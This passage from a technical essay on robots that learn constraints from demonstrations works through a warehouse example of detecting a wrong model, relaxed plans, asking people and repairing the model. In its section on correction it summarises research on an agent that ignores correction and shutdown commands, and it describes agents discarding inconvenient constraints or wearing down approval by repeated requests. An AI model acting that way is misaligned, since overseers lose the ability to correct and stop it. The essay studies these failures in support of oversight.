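Suppose 30% of wrong models lack a condition such as the forklift rule and make 90% of new tasks infeasible. Another 50% lack a hazard and make 20% infeasible, and the remaining 20% misjudge the demonstrator and make 15% infeasible. On average, a wrong model then makes 40% of new tasks infeasible. If the shares were 10%, 70% and 20% instead, the average would be 26%, and the probability that the model is wrong after an infeasible result would be 37%. Simulation can estimate how often each kind of error makes a task infeasible, but not how common each kind is.

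An engineer can measure how often one kind of error, a missing feature, produces infeasible results. The engineer simulates a demonstrator that obeys a constraint depending on the feature, leaves the feature out of the learner's hypothesis class, then runs the pipeline and counts the infeasible results.

In the warehouse, we can calculate the result exactly. Suppose that on each trip the forklift is equally likely to stand in A or C and, independently, the task costs are equally likely to be those of task 1 or task 2. As before, B is closed, the person takes the best door still allowed, and the robot's class has only fixed doors. A trip teaches the robot a false prohibition only when the forklift blocks the cheaper of A and C. Each trip therefore has a 1/4 chance of closing A and B, a 1/4 chance of closing C and B, and a 1/2 chance of closing nothing. After n trips, a robot that merges its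 prohibitions has closed all three doors with probability

$$1-2\left(\tfrac34\right)^n+\left(\tfrac12\right)^n.$$

| Demonstrations | Merged constraints close every door | No constraint in the class fits all the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 38% |
| 5 | 56% | 91% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.7% |

The detection rate depends heavily on the number of demonstrations, so a figure such as 0.40 applies only to a particular amount of data. For this error, checking whether any constraint fits is the more sensitive test.

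Anau Montel and colleagues use the same idea more generally. They define each alternative to a model as a deliberate distortion of its simulated data, and train neural networks to recognise the distortions. In one example, the data are a noisy wave of 100 points, and each distortion spans 5, 21 or 61 points. They note that the power of a test, meaning how often it detects a real discrepancy, varies from case to case with the distortions chosen.

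Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, estimates a miss rate for the noisy version of Afriat's test. His algorithm simulates noisy recordings of behaviour that no utility function can explain, counts how often the test accepts them, and then adjusts the prices to lower that rate. For a constraint learner, the counterpart would be to choose the test tasks most likely to expose a wrong model.

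Two studies of reward learning estimate comparable probabilities. Bobu and colleagues did this with people who physically corrected a robot arm. Let E be 1 if the robot's features can explain a push and 0 if they can't. The researchers had told participants what to correct, so they knew E for each push. They fitted one distribution to the values of $\hat\beta$ from explainable pushes and another to the values from unexplainable ones. The robot combines these with a prior:

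$$P(E\mid\hat\beta)\propto P(\hat\beta\mid E)\,P(E).$$

Bobu and colleagues gave the two values of E equal prior probability, and the probability inferred from $\hat\beta$ depends on this choice. If a value of $\hat\beta$ is three times as likely when a push is unexplainable as when it is explainable, equal priors give a 75% probability that the push is unexplainable, while a prior of 20% for unexplainable pushes gives 43%. To apply their design to infeasibility, engineers would need many trials in which they know whether the model is right, each with its own demonstrations and a new task.

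*Robots That Know What to Ask* gets its probabilities by simulating, for every subset of the features, demonstrators who care about those features and ignore the rest. It records how much each feature varies across ten demonstrations and repeats the sampling 500 times. The learner's list of features stays complete throughout, so the simulations cover inattentive demonstrators but not features missing from the learner's list. In the user study, the robot always named the correct feature, because the researchers wanted to test the explanations separately from detection accuracy.

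*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) also removes one or all of the robot's three features, but does so to compare how well different methods learn without them. It doesn't measure how often the robot would notice that a feature is missing. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot asks a person to teach it a new feature when $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the robot would catch more missing features but also make more unnecessary requests.

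Removing features gives only partial estimates, because engineers can remove only features they have thought of. They won't simulate a robot that overlooks the forklift if they don't suspect that the forklift matters. Skalse and Abate's findings on reward learning also make it risky to assume that small errors have small effects.

A limited search found no study that measures how often learned constraints make new tasks infeasible, whether the model is right or wrong. The quadrotor simulation by Chou and colleagues comes close because it draws true constraints from the consistent set, but it counts the robot's violations rather than missing plans. Without such measurements, calculating with a range of detection rates is better than using a single figure. In the original example, a rate of 0.80 gives a 65% probability of a wrong model, and a rate of 0.10 gives 19%. At 0.10, wrong models produce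 infeasible results about as often as right ones do, so the missing plan is almost no evidence against the model.

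## What the agent should do when its model is in doubt

In the previous section's example, an infeasible new task and a failed replay test together raised the probability of a wrong model to 96%. The robot still should not ignore the learned constraints and take the best route, because evidence that the constraints are wrong does not show that violating them is safe. In the warehouse, the merged prohibitions on all three doors were certainly wrong as a set, but door B was closed, and A or C was dangerous whenever the forklift stood in it.

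### The expected loss of a relaxed plan

A relaxed plan is one the planner finds after dropping some learned constraints. Suppose violating the true constraint carries a penalty of 100 and the three probabilities are those from the previous section. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Explanation | Probability | Chance that the relaxed plan violates the true constraint | Contribution to expected loss |
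|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, consistent set too wide | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Right model, unsafe task | 0.02 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Wrong model | 0.96 | 0.3 | 28.8 |

The relaxed plan has an expected loss of about 31. If stopping has a loss of 3 because the task stays undone, and asking a person has a loss of 1, the robot should ask.

Most of the relaxed plan's loss comes from the case in which the model is wrong, which is the case that seemed to justify the plan. Even if the agent were certain that its model was wrong, the loss would only fall from 31 to 30. The relaxed plan would beat stopping only if its chance of a violation under a wrong model were below about 0.8%. It could not beat asking even if that chance were zero, because the losses in the other two rows already add up to 2.2.

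The 0.3 is too low for the warehouse. A planner that picks one of the three doors at random breaks the real rule two times in three, because B is closed and the forklift blocks either A or C. With the other figures unchanged, the expected loss is 66.

The ranking depends on the costs. If the robot carries urgent medicine and stopping costs 40, the relaxed plan is better than stopping, so it is the better choice when nobody can answer in time. The cost of asking assumes reliable answers. If the person wrongly clears a forbidden route with probability q, asking costs 1 + 100q, which is less than the original cost of stopping only while q is below 2%.

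| Response | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in a known safe state | The robot can reach one, and its safety doesn't depend on the constraints in doubt | Stopping is dangerous, or the task is urgent |
| Repeat a demonstrated behaviour | The task, the dynamics and the relevant circumstances match | A circumstance that nobody recorded has changed |
| Ask the demonstrator | The person knows the rule and understands the question | The answer is right for today but the robot applies it too widely |
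| Hand over control | Someone is available and can see the hazard | The person has too little time or information |
| Follow a least-violating plan | Breaking fewer learned constraints is safer | The robot breaks a real rule and keeps a false one |

### Stopping or repeating what worked

A stationary robot can usually stay where it is. A moving robot should stop at a place where the demonstrator came to rest, or one that somebody has independently confirmed to be safe. It should not choose a place from the learned guaranteed-safe set, because that set is meaningless if no constraint fits the demonstrations. The warehouse robot should wait in the hall it started from, out of the forklift's way.

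Repeating a demonstration works if the conditions are the same. In task 1, the person went through door C while the forklift was at A, so going through C is safe when the forklift is at A again. But it is hard to know which conditions have to match. The robot's features don't include the forklift, so a comparison based on them would also approve door C when the forklift is standing in it. The comparison needs raw recordings, such as video, or a person who was there.

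For cost budgets, a robot can mix familiar and new behaviour. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) presents an algorithm, S-OPS, that starts with a policy known to stay strictly within the budget. In each round it randomises between this policy and a new one, and it sets the odds using upper estimates of the costs, so that the constraints hold with high probability. In a simple version, let the known policy cost $c_0$, the new one at most $c_1$, and the budget be d. The share λ of runs that use the known policy must satisfy

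$$\lambda c_0+(1-\lambda)c_1\le d\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda\ge\frac{c_1-d}{c_1-c_0}.$$

With costs of 0.02 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the robot has to use the known policy in at least five runs out of six. A hard constraint has a budget of zero, so the robot can never use a new policy that might violate it.

### Choosing what to ask

In the navigation problem with the carpet and the inner door, Zhang and colleagues work out which question to ask when the robot has no plan that it knows to be safe. A safe plan exists once the person has permitted at least one item in every minimal conflict. None exists once the person has refused at least one item on every candidate route. Their simpler scoring rule measures how much an answer about item φ, which has probability p of being permitted, should advance either result:

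$$h(\varphi)=p\cdot\frac{\text{conflicts that contain }\varphi}{\text{all remaining conflicts}}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{\text{routes that use }\varphi}{\text{all remaining routes}}.$$

In one of the paper's examples, both routes use item 1, one also uses item 2, and the other also uses item 3. The minimal conflicts are {1} and {2, 3}. Item 1 has a 50% chance of being permitted, and each of the others has a 60% chance. Item 1 scores 0.75 and the others score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about item 1 first. This strategy needs 1.7 questions on average. A robot that starts with the most likely item on the most likely route needs 2.24, because it may ask about item 2 or 3 before it learns that item 1 blocks both routes.

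Zhang and colleagues tested this rule and a more elaborate one on simulated grids with randomly placed carpets. Both needed close to the fewest possible questions. With 14 carpets, computing each best question exactly took about 41 seconds, far longer than either rule took.

Their method assumes that the robot's list of items is adequate and that the person understands it. When the list itself is in doubt, a question that unblocks today's task may reveal nothing about the cause of the problem. Suppose the warehouse robot considers three causes: a missing condition such as the forklift (probability 0.5), a person who likes detours (0.3), and a rule that changed between the two trips (0.2). The forklift is now at C. If each cause determines the answer, the expected information from a question is

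$$-\sum_{\text{answers }y}P(y)\log_2P(y).$$

| Question | Missing condition | Detours | Changed rule | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I use door A now? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| Was something standing in door A when you took C? | Yes | No | No | 1 bit |
| Why did you take C when A was shorter? | The forklift was there | To see a colleague | A was closed that day | 1.49 bits |

The first question lets the robot go through the door but leaves all three causes as likely as before. If the robot stores the answer as "A is always open", it will drive into the forklift on another day. The open question distinguishes all three causes, but the robot has to interpret a free-form answer. A yes-or-no question about a particular trip is a reasonable compromise if somebody has thought of the right obstacle to ask about.

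### Least-violating plans

The agent can also try to reach the goal while breaking as few constraints as possible. Hauser (2013), in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*, looks for the fewest geometric constraints whose removal opens a path from start to goal. *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* recommends this approach when crossing an obstacle is difficult but possible, as with rough ground or doors the robot can open.

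A count treats all violations alike, so *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) also uses duration and priority. A rule's "level of unsafety" is its priority multiplied by the smallest total time that must be cut from the trajectory for the rest to obey the rule. If a car leaves the right lane for 4 seconds to pass a parked lorry, and the lane rule has priority 2, the level is 8. The planner compares the most important group of rules first and uses lower groups only to break ties. Among the trajectories with the lowest level of unsafety, it picks the fastest.

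*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) relaxes rules in a preset order until a trajectory exists. In one scenario, no trajectory obeyed every rule, and relaxing the minimum-speed rule was enough. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) falls back on a planner that minimizes violations when the ordinary planner finds no solution. The paper lists overly restrictive specifications and incorrect assumptions among the possible causes.

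In the work of Reyes Castro and colleagues, people supply the rules and their priorities. The rules are sound, and the only trouble is that the car can't obey them all at once. A robot with a doubtful learned constraint is in a different position, because it measures violations with the model that may be wrong. If $V(\xi,\theta)$ is the amount by which trajectory ξ violates θ, the planner returns

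$$\hat\xi=\arg\min_{\xi}V(\xi,\hat\theta),$$

while the harm depends on $V(\hat\xi,\theta^*)$. When the model is misspecified, a small value of one implies nothing about the other. With all three doors forbidden and the forklift at A, each door counts as one violation under the learned constraint. Under the real rule, A and B are violations and C is not. The planner can't see the difference, so it breaks the tie by task cost.

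Chou and colleagues handle cases too complex for their exact method by sampling constraints from the consistent set and using Hauser's method to find a route that violates as few of them as possible. The share of sampled constraints that the route violates estimates its risk only if the true constraint could have been sampled.

Reyes Castro and colleagues also require every candidate trajectory to reach the goal, so the planner can't choose to stand still, however high the level of unsafety. A robot that uses such a planner needs a separate limit on that level, above which it stops.

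### Obedience when the features are wrong

A robot can also hand over control by following a person's orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when obeying is better than acting on an inferred reward. In its model, a person orders an action at each step. The robot estimates the person's reward from the orders so far, then takes the best action under that estimate, even if the person ordered a different one. Milli and colleagues prove that with a correct model, the optimal robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Since people give imperfect orders, it usually does better.

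Errors in the robot's list of features affect how often it obeys and how much it earns. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and some earned less than they would have by obeying every order. Robots with superfluous features obeyed more often than they did with the correct list, but still earned more than they would have by obeying every order.

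If the robot's reward model has a single feature, the reward is a weight times that feature, so the best of ten actions is always the one with the highest or the lowest feature value. No nonzero weight explains an order to take any of the other eight, and a weight of zero makes all the actions equal, so the case resembles an empty consistent set. The robot disregards such an order just when it should suspect that its features are wrong.

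Milli and colleagues base a test on this resemblance. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally, and for each one it checks whether an estimate of the reward based on that order alone would lead it to do what the person asked. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should nearly always pass if its features are adequate, because it follows a first order whenever some reward makes that order the best choice. If the robot fails too often, it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

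The results concern rewards and simulated people, so they apply to constraints only by analogy. They support deferring to a person when the robot's features can't explain what the person does. But the person's orders can still be unsafe. For example, a person may order the robot through a door without having seen the forklift.

### An agent that ignores correction

Deferring to people is of little use if the agent uses its faulty model to decide when to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs such a case. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot works for a person whose reward it has to infer, so it has a reason to follow instructions that carry information about the reward.

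Carey's robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action either gains 2 or loses 50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better for both values of θ, and no instruction can change the robot's choice. The robot loses 50 when this error occurs and θ is 1, which is 5% of all cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

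Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the faulty robot can avoid the state in which the command works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down fails too, because a sound robot would also shut down and do nothing useful.

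Carey also shows how the test by Milli and colleagues can miss an error. Suppose the person always chooses a good action, but the robot's model treats that action and a bad one as the same. The robot predicts the person perfectly, passes the test, and from then on performs the bad action. The forklift could cause the same failure if the robot records only "went through C", because it then can't distinguish a trip through a clear door from one through a blocked door.

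These constructed examples use convenient numbers and don't show how often real systems would fail this way. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* replies that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, but grants that some methods are more fragile than others. This favors Carey's module, because a short piece of code that stops the motors has fewer ways to go wrong than a learned model of what people want.

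A later paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves that, for a broad class of decision problems, no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five of the standard criteria for accepting correction. It instead proposes separate safety objectives that take effect before the agent considers the task reward. For a robot with doubtful constraints, the practical equivalent is a stop command that neither the planner nor the diagnosis can override.

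### Who may relax a constraint

An agent that is allowed to call its constraints mistaken may end up discarding the inconvenient ones, even if it isn't trying to cheat. It usually questions a learned constraint when that constraint blocks a task, so it checks for false prohibitions but almost never for missing ones. If it removes every constraint that looks doubtful, it will become more permissive over many tasks.

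When a robot doubts a learned constraint, it may report that the constraint is probably wrong, name the conflict and attach the recordings, but its planner should keep using the constraint until someone with authority changes it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, hold that a trustworthy agent should change only those features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. Their 2020 method uses Chinneck's minimal conflicts but forbids the agent to drop a constraint without the user's permission. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) likewise recommends that a separate authority, such as a safety operator or an automated verification system, approve manoeuvres that deliberately break a specification.

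Approval is less reliable when an agent can keep asking. If a person wrongly says yes 2% of the time and the agent asks about ten real prohibitions, the chance of at least one wrong permission is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The person should see the earlier refusals along with each new request. It also helps to run the replay test and the search for a fitting constraint on a schedule, so that constraints aren't reviewed only when they block a task.

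An agent needs less supervision to tighten its constraints than to relax them. If a robot treats doors A and C as always allowed and then learns to avoid any door with a forklift in it, the new rule only removes options, so the robot can adopt it at once. The robot that has forbidden all three doors needs permission to adopt the same rule, because the rule would let it use a door it had forbidden.

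### Repairing the model

Once the robot has stopped or received instructions, an engineer can repair the model in these steps:

1. Set aside some demonstrations for testing, and keep the old model for comparison.
2. Add one thing: a feature, a type of constraint or a parameter of the demonstrator model.
3. Refit, and check that some constraint in the new class fits the remaining demonstrations.
4. Score the new model and the old one on the demonstrations set aside.
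5. Replan the blocked task with the new model.

The earlier tests suggest what to add. If no number of forbidden regions can explain the demonstrations, the class needs a new type of constraint. If a person's odd choices correlate with something in the recordings, it may be the missing feature. A new demonstrator parameter is the easiest addition, but it needs evidence from outside the recordings, such as the benchmark for β.

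A person can teach the robot a feature that nobody has programmed. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the person guides the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, and a neural network learns a score that decreases along the path. In the warehouse, someone could record the forklift backing out of a doorway. The more recent *Robots That Know What to Ask* chooses questions about features already on the robot's list, so it becomes useful once the robot has learned the missing feature.

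If the forklift's position is a feature, each door can be always open, always closed, or closed only while the forklift is in it. Three doors give $3^3=27$ hypotheses. The person avoided A when the forklift was in it and used A when it was clear, and did the same with C, so each of these doors must be closed only while the forklift is in it. The person passed up B both times, though the forklift was elsewhere, so B is always closed. Only one of the 27 hypotheses fits these choices, and it is the real rule.

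The new model's fit is weak evidence because the engineer chose the feature after seeing the failure. If we hold out task 2, task 1 leaves four hypotheses, and only one of them predicts that the person will take A in task 2. With equal weights, the new model gives that choice a probability of 0.25, which is better than the old class's zero but worse than the one in three from guessing at random among the three doors.

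New trips make a better test, since the repaired model predicts each one exactly. Only trips on which the forklift blocks the lower-cost of A and C are useful. As in the predictive check, five such trips are enough to rule out random choice at the 5% level.

### The price of a larger class

Adding features also allows more false constraints that fit the same recordings. Suppose task 1 was in the morning and task 2 in the afternoon, and the engineer adds the time of day as well. A door can now also be closed only in the morning or only in the afternoon, which gives $5^3=125$ hypotheses. Four fit the recordings, and B is closed in all four. The next trip is in the morning, with the forklift at C.

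| When A is closed | When C is closed | Doors open on the new trip |
|---|---|---|
| With the forklift in it | With the forklift in it | A |
| With the forklift in it | In the afternoon | A and C |
| In the morning | With the forklift in it | None |
| In the morning | In the afternoon | C |

No door is open in every row, so the robot again has no robust plan, although the class now contains the real rule. If the four hypotheses are equally likely, the best available plan has a violation probability of 0.5. This time the remedy is more data. One demonstration in these conditions, with task 2's costs, would show the person taking A although C is cheaper, and only the top row fits that choice. Asking whether the time of day matters could give the same result sooner.

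Milli and colleagues conclude that giving a robot too many features is far better than giving it too few. With extra features, their robot obeys more often, whereas a robust planner refuses more tasks. Both errors are cautious and shrink as data accumulate, unlike the error from a missing feature. But if a robot refuses most tasks, its owner comes under pressure to switch the constraints off. It therefore makes sense to add only features that someone has reason to think matter, and to collect demonstrations that distinguish between them.

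### Conditions for resuming the task

Before the robot resumes the blocked task with the repaired model, these conditions should hold:

- At least one constraint in the new class fits all the demonstrations, and the demonstrations pass the replay test in the form the planner uses.
- The new model predicts demonstrations that played no part in the repair, and predicts them better than the old model did.
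- The planner finds a robust plan. If it finds only a plan with some risk of violation, a person has seen the risk and accepted it.
- The plan avoids every hazard that someone has confirmed independently.
- Someone with authority has approved each relaxed prohibition, including the circumstances in which the permission applies.
- The robot can observe those circumstances while it works, and it treats a door as blocked when it can't see whether the forklift is there.
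- The stop command works, and the robot can reach a safe state from every point on the plan.

A record of safe trips can't replace the approval. With the figures used above, going ahead beats stopping only if the probability of a violation is below 3%. Establishing that with 95% confidence from trips alone would require 99 supervised trips without a violation. A person who knows the warehouse can state the forklift rule in one sentence, and a few supervised trips can then show whether the robot has encoded it correctly. If a later demonstration contradicts the repaired model, the approval lapses and the robot stops again.
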